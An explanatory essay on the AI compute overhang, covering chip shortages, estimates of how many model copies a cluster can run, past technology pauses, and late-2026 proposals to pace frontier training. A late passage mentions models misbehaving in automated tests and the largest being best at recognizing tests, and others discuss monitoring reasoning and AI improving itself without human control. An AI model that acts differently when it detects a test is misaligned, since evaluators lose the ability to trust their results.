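Rental prices are also easy to misread. SpaceX has sold access to finished data centers for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt a year, two to three times the usual rate. Customers paid that premium mainly to have chips immediately rather than in a year or two. But companies sign most contracts long before construction is complete, because builders need a customer to borrow. Dylan Patel expects most compute to rent for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027.

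The shortage could also ease because demand falls short of expectations. The Information's *AI Stocks' Big Worry* describes investors' fear of a chip glut, and Altman's warning to Samsung is consistent with that fear. Falling share prices don't show that chips are idle, though. Lower rents for the same chips, looser limits on subscribers, and new memory contracts at lower prices would be better evidence. If those appeared while usage kept rising, Altman would be right about construction. If usage stalled as well, the shortage would have ended because of weak demand. On present evidence, OpenAI's position will probably improve in 2027, but a general surplus before 2028 would most likely require a fall in demand, since new memory factories take too long to build.

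### What a shortage says about research

A shortage means that buyers want more of something at its current price than sellers can supply, so a higher price can end it without any new chips. Many AI customers pay a flat fee. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that someone who uses a $20 subscription ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much but pays nothing extra. Companies therefore limit how much each subscriber can do. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that paying Anthropic customers were running into such limits and outages. Those customers' demand shows how valuable the existing model is to them, but it does not show how much faster Anthropic would have found a better method with more chips.

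Suppose a developer uses 2 gigawatts to serve customers and 3 for research and training, and then gets another gigawatt. If it gives all of the new capacity to customers, their usage limits disappear and research continues as before. If it gives all of it to research, progress may speed up a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether its researchers were waiting for chips or for ideas. The length of the customer queue can't be used to tell which.

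The shortage slows research if a company takes chips from its researchers to serve customers. Dylan Patel thinks the opposite happened at Anthropic in mid-2026. The company kept adding compute each month while its revenue grew more slowly than before, so he infers that a rising share of new chips went to research and training. If Anthropic gives up as much as $50 million a year per megawatt to run more experiments, its managers must expect the experiments to be worth more than that. Such a choice is better evidence of a hardware limit on research than any waiting list, because the company could have used the same chips profitably elsewhere. But Patel is an outsider inferring this from revenue, and the managers could be wrong about what the extra experiments will find.

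## Estimates of what one large cluster could run

The overhang argument holds only if a single cluster can both train a very powerful model and run it on a useful scale. A gigawatt of current hardware could train a much larger model than any Epoch AI has on record. A gigawatt can power up to about 700,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, each capable of about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Running at 30% of that speed for 100 days, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 18 times as much as xAI used for Grok 4. If scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising with compute at their past rate, the larger run would add about 19 points. That is more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, but nobody knows whether it would make the model powerful enough for the overhang argument to hold. It is easier to estimate how many copies of a finished model a cluster could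 run.

### Why a training cluster can run so many copies

In training, the chips pass each token forward through the model to get a prediction, then work backward to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The forward pass takes about two FLOP per active parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and the backward pass takes about four. Running the trained model needs only the forward pass, so the cluster can process about three times as many tokens per second as it did in training, if the chips reach the same share of their peak speed.

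Let N be the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the length of the training run in seconds. Then

training speed = 6ND/T FLOP per second

running speed = (6ND/T) / 2N = 3D/T tokens per second

The model's size cancels out of this estimate. A larger model takes more computation per token to run, but training it on the same text in the same time also takes a proportionally larger cluster. The LessWrong post *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* derives the same factor of three. It also considers the possibility that AI needs extra training data to learn long tasks, which would require a larger training cluster that could then run more copies.

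Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. The cluster processes about 3.5 million tokens a second in training, so it could process about 10 million a second when running the model. If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, the cluster could run about a million copies at once. Developers already use clusters to run many copies of a model during reinforcement learning.

### Memory, long texts and long reasoning

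A million is too high for most real work, because generating text uses the chips less efficiently than training does. In training, the chips can process all the tokens of a document at once, but when the model writes, they often sit idle while data arrives from memory. Running many copies together helps because the chips can read the parameters once for all of them, but they still have to read each copy's record of its own text separately.

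Epoch AI modeled how many tokens a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could process when running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Serving more requests at once raises the rack's total output up to about 870 requests if each is 8,000 tokens long, but only up to about 130 if each is 25,000 tokens long. Epoch AI then compared its predictions with 111 real tests and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their stated calculating speed but only 30% of their stated memory speed. That cut its estimate for a rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

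These figures allow a rough correction to the estimate of a million copies. If a rack trained a model of this size at 30% of its peak 8-bit speed, the factor of three implies that it could generate about 1.7 million tokens a second when running the model. Epoch AI's estimates are much lower, and they fall steeply as requests get longer.

| Text the model reads before writing 1,000 tokens | Share of the simple estimate | Copies at 10 tokens a second |
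|---|---|---|
| Ignored, as in the simple estimate | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 8,000 tokens | 24% | 240,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 7% | 70,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.6% | 6,000 |

The last row is too pessimistic for agents because Epoch AI assumes that the model processes the whole text again for every request. If the provider keeps an agent's record in memory between steps, the model has to process only the new text.

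However, the records take up memory, and there may not be enough of it, as a reader objected in the discussion under *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, another LessWrong post. In the reader's example, a future model has 100 trillion parameters and each copy's record takes up 1% as much memory as the model does. A million copies would need around 10 million GPUs just to hold their records, however fast the GPUs could calculate. Another reader thought the problem was smaller, since developers were charging only three to five times as much for the tokens a model writes as for those it reads. The first reader replied that prices average over many short requests, which need hardly any memory.

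In recent tests, the number of agents a system could serve depended heavily on its chip. According to Nvidia, the AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at a required speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A GB300, one of the company's newest chips, could serve 57.5 agents, while an H200, from the previous generation, could serve 1.4.

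DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips of that previous generation. Based on the factor of three, those chips could run about 900,000 copies of V3 at 10 tokens a second. At the H200's rate in the benchmark, the same number of chips would serve about 2,900 agents. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmark uses V4 Pro, a larger model than V3, and sets its own minimum speeds. Even so, an estimate based only on the chips' arithmetic speed can be too high by a factor of a hundred or more on older hardware.

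Long reasoning lowers the number of tasks a cluster can handle at once, even if the number of tokens stays the same. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a model needs 100 times as much computation per task, the developer can run it on only 1% as many tasks. As a rule of thumb for the gain in quality, the paper suggests that each tenfold increase in computation at the time of use is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. Using 100 times as much computation on a task would then improve the answer about as much as a 25-fold larger pretraining run. The gain is largest on tasks with answers that a program can check and on tasks that take people a long time, and many methods eventually stop improving as computation increases.

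This trade-off matters for the sufficiency premise because running more copies and making each copy more capable compete for the same chips in a cluster. If the first model as capable as a skilled person has to reason at great length to reach that level, it could at first cost more to run than the person's wages.

### How the published estimates compare

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) contains the best-known calculation. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a cluster of about 24,000 H100 GPUs. Each H100 could generate about 2,000 tokens a second with the trained model, enough for 50 copies at 40 tokens a second each, so the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. devrandom assumed that the same ratio of copies to training GPUs would hold for AGI.

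A later LessWrong post, *Counting AGIs*, collects three other estimates. Tom Davidson calculated how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in an October 2024 essay, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made his estimate in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on all the AI chips made from 2025 through 2027. It calculates the number of chips from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply.

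| Estimate | Hardware | Number it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | GPT-4's training cluster | 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second |
| devrandom, 2024 | Llama 3's training cluster | 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | All the chips available for running AGI when it arrives | Perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people |
| Amodei, 2024 | A training cluster of about 2027 | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed |
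| Li and Bye, 2026 | AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 | Tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best models, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro |

Davidson's figure is another way of expressing the factor of three. He assumed that GPT-4's training run used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. He estimated that GPT-4 had 500 billion parameters, so each token takes about 10¹² FLOP and the cluster could generate 3 million tokens a second.

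Amodei's estimate looks far larger, partly because he counts differently. He said AI can write a page in about 20 seconds, or around 30 tokens a second, and called that 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Davidson counted 10 tokens a second as one person's output. At Amodei's speed, two million copies would write about 60 million tokens a second, six times what the cluster in the worked example could produce. Running "millions of copies" would therefore require a larger cluster or a much longer training text than in that example, but neither would have to be absurdly large.

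Li and Bye's numbers can be used to check a more casual estimate by Dwarkesh Patel, who suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a gigawatt might support roughly a million white-collar workers. He mentioned the figure in passing to work out what such a workforce could earn, and did not derive it. Li and Bye calculate that agents on the best models, running day and night, would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A full week has 4.2 times as many hours as a 40-hour working week, so this would take about 33 million to 167 million agents.

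At Nvidia's figure of 57.5 agents per GB300, the estimated 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents correspond to about 33 million chips. The same chips would therefore run about one to five agents each on the best models. A gigawatt can power up to 700,000 chips, which could run about 700,000 to 3.5 million such agents. Patel's estimate of one million is well within that range, or conservative if the comparison is in working hours.

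Dylan Patel estimated that Anthropic pretrained Mythos on less than 200 megawatts. At the same rate, GB300s drawing that much power would support at most 140,000 to 700,000 agents. A developer with 5 gigawatts could run 25 times as many, but it would have to stop all its other work, giving up its revenue and experiments.

Even the lower figures are large compared with the number of AI researchers. *Counting AGIs* puts that number between thousands and tens of thousands, so 140,000 agents on one cluster would outnumber the researchers several times over. This is good evidence of a hardware overhang for running AI, although it doesn't show that the agents could do the researchers' jobs.

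### Whether waiting makes the surplus larger

Gwern, an independent writer on AI, argues in a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten that delay makes this overhang worse. If the decisive model arrives later, it will be trained on a larger cluster, but the hardware needed to run one copy grows much more slowly than the cluster. If a future GPT-7 takes a hundred million GPUs to train but fewer than 100 to run, OpenAI would have millions of GPT-7s as soon as training finished.

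The argument depends on how developers divide their compute between larger models and more text. In the usual version, given by a reader of AI Impacts' blog, a model three times as large is trained on three times as much text, so it takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. Davidson made the same assumption, with ten times as much text for each new model, when he estimated 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

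Under the formula 3D/T, the number of copies rises only if developers train on more tokens or finish training sooner. If the gigawatt run of 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP uses 300 trillion tokens, the model has 5 trillion active parameters and the cluster can run about 10 million copies. If the developer can find only 30 trillion good tokens, the same compute produces a model with 50 trillion active parameters, and the number of copies is back to a million.

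DeepSeek used a little over twice as much text for V4 as for V3, so the amount is still growing, but not tenfold with each generation. Gwern is probably right about the direction, but a shortage of good text would weaken the effect. So would longer reasoning, which Gwern could not have taken into account in a comment from early 2024.

Another reader, replying on AI Impacts' blog, thought small changes in the ratio of training to running costs matter little, and the absolute cost of running a model matters more. That seems right for most purposes. The owner of a million capable agents can do much the same things whether the cluster that trained them was a thousand or a million times larger than one copy needs. The ratio matters mainly when other developers get the model's parameters, because they could then run it without paying for a cluster large enough to train it.

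### From many copies to results

Many copies are most useful when there are many separate tasks, such as answering customers or fixing unrelated software bugs. On such tasks, twice as many copies can do almost twice as much work. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* argues that a company with twice the compute can double its output by running twice as many copies, if the extra output does not lower prices. The company could also use some of the additional compute to train a better model, which would improve every copy.

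Running more copies helps less when the model cannot do the job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its staff's work (*Our latest work*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A manager could have ten copies attempt each task, but would still have to recognize the best attempt, and all ten might make the same mistake. Dwarkesh Patel qualified his estimate by saying that current models are far from able to do a white-collar worker's whole job.

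Mathematics is a favorable case because a computer can check a formal proof. If one attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 100,000 have a chance of more than 99.99%. The checker identifies the correct proof, so nobody has to read the failed ones. But copies of one model are not fully independent, and more attempts will not help if the proof needs an idea that the model never produces.

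The leaderless "swarms" Altman describes have up to 10,000 agents. At one to five agents per chip, a swarm of that size needs 2,000 to 10,000 chips, or about 3 to 14 megawatts. At Dylan Patel's price of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, that costs roughly $80,000 to $600,000 a day. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it would cost at most about $10,000 a day. A one-gigawatt cluster could run 70 to 350 of these swarms at once on the best models, so a well-funded developer can already work on many hard problems this way without using most of its hardware.

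It is harder to say whether the agents in a swarm achieve more together than they would separately. In 2024, a reader of devrandom's post asked whether intelligence "stacks", so that a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 might together be as smart as GPT-7. The reader thought it mostly did not, because elaborate methods for combining several answers helped only a little, and human organizations get far more work done than one person without being much smarter. That was before reasoning models, and today's agents work together much better than those of 2024. But the comparison with organizations is still fair, because both organizations and swarms have to divide the problem and combine the results.

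Copies of a model do have one advantage over employees in that they can share what they learn. Another reader described how this might work with millions of copies doing ordinary tasks. When a copy encounters a new or difficult task, it would send a few kilobytes of text to a central cluster of a few thousand GPUs. The cluster would keep training the model on these examples and send every copy a small update, so that none is more than a few hours behind. A skeptic objected that training a model on one kind of task often makes it worse at others, and that specialized models might do better than a million identical ones. Developers can work around this by mixing tasks in training or by giving each kind of specialist its own updates.

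DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows that repeated work by copies of a model can produce a better model. Its neural network evaluated individual positions, and a search procedure used those evaluations to look many moves ahead, which made the program a stronger player than the network alone. Forethought describes how DeepMind had two copies play 25,000 games using this search, then trained the network to predict the moves chosen with search and the results of the games. DeepMind repeated the cycle with the improved network. The method worked because the rules of Go determine who won. Proofs and computer programs can be checked in a similar way, but there is no such clear test for a research plan or a business strategy.

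Some work cannot be divided among agents. If 10% of a project has to be done in sequence, a million agents can finish the project at most ten times as fast as one. Suppose a proof requires a chain of 10 million tokens, with each thought depending on the last. At 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users will accept, the chain takes more than three days, and adding agents does not shorten it. devrandom suggests using faster chips for such tasks. Groq's chips could run a 70-billion-parameter model at 300 tokens a second, which would cut the time to about nine hours. But the model was trained on different chips, so a large training cluster may not provide that speed.

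Large experiments could also limit research, as in the economic models, no matter how many agents the cluster can run. If testing a new training method takes the whole cluster for a month, the agents that proposed it have to stop working for that month.

A cluster alone is least sufficient for research that depends on physical tests. A hundred thousand agents could suggest more drug candidates or battery materials than any laboratory could make. They might also choose better ones, so that the laboratory needs fewer attempts. But cells would grow no faster, and a trial that has to follow patients for two years would still take that long.

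### What falling costs mean for a fixed cluster

Better methods could increase the number of copies a cluster can run after it is complete. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says this is faster than for any other transformative technology in history. In January 2025, a user paid about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, the price was 0.04 cents a question.

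Prices fall partly because of competition and better chips, neither of which helps a cluster that already exists. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and estimates that better methods account for about threefold after removing those two effects. At that rate, a cluster that can run a million copies today could run 3 million equally capable ones in one year and 27 million in three. If methods alone produced the 13-fold fall in prices, it could run 13 million in one year and 2.2 billion in three. The overhang at the threefold rate is still large, but after three years it is about 80 times smaller than at the 13-fold rate.

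How fast costs fall also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* cites another analysis in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of math problems and 3.2-fold on another. The cost of using agents for research may therefore fall more slowly than the cost on the benchmark where progress was fastest.

OpenAI's recent models show how quickly prices can drop near the frontier. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra tied Claude Fable 5.1 for the highest score on a broad index of tests, at about 40% of Fable's cost per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Two months later, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15% of Astra's cost. If the whole saving came from using less computation, a fixed cluster could do nearly seven times as many tasks at that level as it could in September.

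But OpenAI's prices need not follow its costs. Epoch AI guesses that half of what OpenAI charges for its models is gross profit, while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. When its revenue per megawatt was highest, Anthropic could have cut its prices by two-thirds and still covered the cost of its compute, without making its models any more efficient. Fewer tokens per task would be better evidence of a real saving in compute. Astra used the fewest tokens of any agent in Artificial Analysis's coding test, but this is incomplete evidence because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

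The calculation for a fixed cluster requires the FLOP and memory that both models use per task on the same chips when they reach the same score. Developers rarely publish either figure. Comparisons across chips can be misleading. In Nvidia's test of agents, moving the same DeepSeek model from an H200 to a GB300 increased the number of agents per chip about 41-fold. Someone who bought H200s in 2024 doesn't get the part of that gain that comes from the new chip.

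If models at an existing level of capability become cheaper to run, that also doesn't mean the cluster can train more capable ones. Developers often distill cheap models from larger ones, which needed the big cluster for training. A developer that stopped building data centers in 2026 could expect to run many more copies of a model as good as today's best by 2028. Its ability to train a much better model would depend on gains in training efficiency, which the price of running a model does not measure.

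## Whether past pauses and shortages were followed by sudden catch-up

If a developer stops building data centers, only better methods can improve its next model. Opponents of slowing AI down argue that if governments or developers instead hold models back while companies keep building, hardware will pile up and make later progress sudden.

### The argument against waiting

Suppose governments ban training runs above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, for two years. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, there will be about seven times as much when the ban ends. If researchers also make training three times as efficient each year, each chip will do nine times as much useful work. Together, these gains would multiply effective compute by about 60, and a developer could use that increase in a single training run lasting three or four months. Two years of progress would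 arrive almost at once, without anyone having had experience with the models in between.

On this argument, a pause does harm because the catch-up afterward is fast, which leaves less time to test each model and adapt to it. The catch-up can cancel the delay, but it does not make powerful AI arrive earlier than it would have without a pause.

Altman made the argument in February 2023 in an essay called "Planning for AGI and Beyond". He thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive early and for much more powerful systems to follow slowly. He wrote that an early arrival would make this slow takeoff more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang". But he also wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows.

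His later plans to expand chip-making and build a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week seem to conflict with this reasoning. Critics objected that someone worried about an overhang should not want far more chips to exist when AGI arrives.

The best reply is that new chips add to a training overhang only if developers don't use them for larger training runs. If they do, AGI comes sooner and there is no gap to close. But developers have not always used new chips this way, as OpenAI's smaller final training run for GPT-5 showed. The reply also fails for an overhang in running models, because more chips allow more copies of the first AGI to run.

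### Other technologies that stalled

If holding a technology back usually led to a jump, history should contain examples. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases in which progress stopped for a while and then was unusually fast until the technology returned to its old trend. He found no clear example.

This is a reason not to treat catch-up as a general rule, but it is fairly weak evidence about AI. A reader of AI Impacts' blog objected that many technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, so nothing accumulates when that research stops. AI might instead be limited by compute, which the reader expected to keep getting cheaper even if frontier AI development paused.

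The land speed record comes fairly close to the pattern of a pause followed by sudden catch-up. It rose from 204 miles per hour in 1927 to 394 in 1947, and then nobody broke it for 16 years. Jet engines were improving quickly in aircraft during that time, but the rules for cars required the engine to drive the wheels. In 1963 Craig Breedlove broke the record in a three-wheeled vehicle with a surplus jet-fighter engine, and the rules soon allowed jet cars. By November 1965 the record was 601 miles per hour. If it had kept rising at its average pace from 1927 to 1947, it would have reached about 563.

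The record caught up because cars could use jet engines that air forces had paid to develop for their own purposes. AI was in a similar position in 2012, when video game players were paying for better GPUs. But in 2026, AI companies and their customers pay for most of the advanced chips that AI uses. If a long pause made investors doubt that better models were coming, companies would order fewer chips and less hardware would pile up.

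Hardware would probably still grow during a pause on frontier training, though. Use of existing models has been rising faster than the capacity to serve them, so a limit on new models would leave a lot of demand for chips. The reader's objection is therefore partly right. Hardware would keep improving, but the pause would affect its growth.

### When a limit would lead to a jump

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* examines a cap on training compute, the policy most likely to create an overhang. Such a cap leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if they can then largely catch up to where they would have been without the cap.

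A cap could end suddenly if the law behind it expired on a fixed date, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it for fear that a foreign rival was getting ahead. If the cap is permanent and nobody can evade it, the unused hardware makes no difference to training. If regulators raise the cap gradually, developers use up the surplus hardware in steps. AI Impacts therefore advises anyone designing a cap to plan what comes after it.

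The second condition depends on whether developers can skip the intermediate models. At one extreme, progress follows an underlying curve, and a developer returns to it as soon as the limit ends. At the other, progress resumes at the old rate, and a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind. AI Impacts expects something in between, because a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4.5's very large training run supports this.

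A pause would also interrupt several feedback loops. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, produce useful data and help with research. A developer that had trained no better models for two years would have missed these benefits, so its position afterward would be worse than the simple calculation of a 60-fold gain suggests. But if a pause applied only to releasing models, developers could keep training them privately and would lose much less.

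### The 300,000-fold scale-up

The largest increase in training compute on record began when researchers found a new use for existing chips. In 2012, AlexNet's developers trained it in about six days on two GPUs made for video games. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have grown about sevenfold over the same period.

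This looks like an overhang for training. Better chips alone can't explain most of the growth, so developers must have used many more chips and run them for longer. They could do that because their first experiments used far less hardware than they could have bought.

However, the increase took more than five years. Until about 2014, most researchers used between one and eight GPUs, because few of them had the software to train on more. They then moved to tens and later hundreds of chips as they learned to divide the work. By the end of this period, Google was also using TPUs, which it had designed for neural networks. Somebody with enough money in 2012 could have bought tens of thousands of GPUs but would not have known how to train one model on all of them.

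The figure of 300,000 also depends heavily on its endpoint. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself, which took far more compute than most training at the time. GPT-3, almost three years later, took only about twice as much. Using data on many more models, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. At that rate, compute would have grown a little over 1,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. That is still far more than Moore's law would explain, but the growth was spread over several years.

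### What happened after GPT-3

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI described GPT-3, the AI researcher Andy Jones published *Are we in an AI overhang?* on LessWrong. He argued that much more powerful systems could have been built for some time, but nobody had realized it would work. GPT-3 had probably cost about $5 million in compute, while the largest technology companies each spent tens of billions of dollars a year on research and equipment. Jones expected GPT-3 to lead companies like Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times as large within months.

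He was right that much larger models would be much better and that companies could afford them, but they arrived more slowly than he predicted. Google's largest language model of early 2022, PaLM, used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. GPT-4 used roughly 65 times as much as GPT-3, but OpenAI didn't release it until March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3. Training compute therefore grew about 4.4-fold a year between the two GPT models, close to the usual pace for the largest training runs.

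Most of the hardware did not exist when Jones wrote, either. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced only in May 2020. The overhang he identified was mostly money that companies had not yet chosen to spend. They still had to buy the chips, connect them and learn to use them, and by the time they had, the surplus had produced fairly ordinary growth.

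OpenAI's recovery in pretraining in 2026, when two years of delayed research and larger clusters may have come together within months, is a better example of sudden catch-up than either of these. Anthropic's figures somewhat strengthen the case that the sudden catch-up was particular to OpenAI. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, and from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 in November for an unreleased model. The loss fell a little over twice as fast in the later period, compared with seven times as fast at OpenAI.

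These cases suggest that a developer can catch up quickly when it already has the chips, methods and staff and faces only one obstacle. Catching up takes years when the developer still has to build the hardware or learn how to use it. A pause in the late 2020s would be closer to the first situation than the GPT-3 case was, because several companies now have gigawatts of working hardware and experience with very large runs.

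### The pacing proposals of late 2026

By late 2026, leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to slow down. In September, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies then coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states.

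Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This partly answers the argument about overhang, because researchers would have had more time with models worth studying even if developers later caught up completely. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and evaluators to confirm that they had, but he was not asking anyone to halt training.

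In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Amodei added principles for legislation, including speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without human control. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, reports that Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also chose to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which Lotz (2026) also reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

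A six-week delay leaves little to catch up on. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, it grows about 12% in six weeks, and methods that improve threefold a year add another 13%. Anthropic's next model might be slightly better than it would have been in November, but the difference would be hard to notice.

Pachocki's proposal could create a larger overhang. He wants developers to agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not exceed a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Altman had warned in 2023 that waiting would leave more of an overhang. Mowshowitz reports that Altman nonetheless called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI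 had published in a while and hoped the field could agree on common limits.

This kind of limit ends when a condition is met, which AI Impacts thinks is one way a cap could disappear suddenly. If the successor to today's monitoring arrived after two years, every developer might become free in the same week to train its next model. Pachocki intends to set further limits after the first, but they would help only if each allowed a fairly small improvement.

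*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that almost every way of slowing AI down leaves something unused that developers could release later. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes one alternative, in which companies would move chips from improving their models to other work. In its example, the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

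| Way of slowing down | What piles up in the meantime |
|---|---|
| Postponing a training run | Better methods and more chips for the run |
| Waiting before a new model may help with research | A finished model that is better than the ones in use |
| A limit on pretraining loss | Methods and hardware that could lower the loss further |
| Moving chips away from capabilities research | Chips that could go back to that research |

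In Dean and Larsen's example, ending the restriction would more than triple the compute for capabilities research almost at once. The company would have had reason to keep buying chips during the restriction because it could use them to serve paying customers. Researchers would still need time to turn the extra chips into better models, whereas a finished model that has been held back for 60 days can be used as soon as the delay ends.

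### Better methods during a limit

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, but he doubts that a limit on pretraining loss would be enough. According to Lorica's summary, one of his worries is that developers would spend the time under the limit finding better ways to train models. Small experimental models have a much higher loss than frontier models, so developers could test ideas on them without breaking the limit and save the ideas that worked for the first large run after it rose.

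AI Impacts doubted that developers held back from larger runs would make much more algorithmic progress than usual, because the two kinds of work don't draw much on the same people and money. But even ordinary progress would be enough to create an overhang. Larsen and colleagues add that somebody could steal or leak the unused methods, and a developer outside the agreement might then benefit from them before the companies that agreed to wait.

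Kaplan's figures show that methods have become important. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A one-gigawatt cluster could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over a day. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any one run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

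A cap on training compute at 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have held back few of Anthropic's models in 2026. The figures also suggest a large overhang for training, at least in raw hardware. It is much less clear what a run 50 or 100 times as large would achieve. Anthropic had enough chips to try a run closer to that size but used them for other things, presumably because it expected to gain more that way.

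A limit on pretraining loss would also not restrict reinforcement learning. Kaplan notes that it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 was more capable. He expects developers under such a limit to train smaller base models more intensively with reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models misbehaved less than its smaller ones after similar training, but Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at recognizing tests. Developers could also cheat by making their loss look worse, with almost no harm to their business, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss.

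Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each one, he measured the loss of the base model, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

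The score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the yearly improvement in that score among models with the same loss. Ivanov found that c was 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Models at a fixed loss therefore improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed when he measured loss on web text or other writing instead of code.

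If the same were true of the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. It would also leave a smaller overhang than a complete halt, because it would hold back only half of the progress. At the rates for open models, a one-year limit would hold back 6.4 points, about what developers have gained from 2.7 times as much training compute.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, particularly under a limit. Developers with no other way to improve their models might put all their effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and progress faster than his estimate implies, but the easy gains from those methods could also run out. The release date in his equation also stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months, including distillation from American models, which would help less if a limit held those models back.

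Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that existing base models are good enough for developers to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. Such a system could then probably build more capable AI without lowering the pretraining loss. In that case the limit would fail, because progress would speed up while it was still in force.

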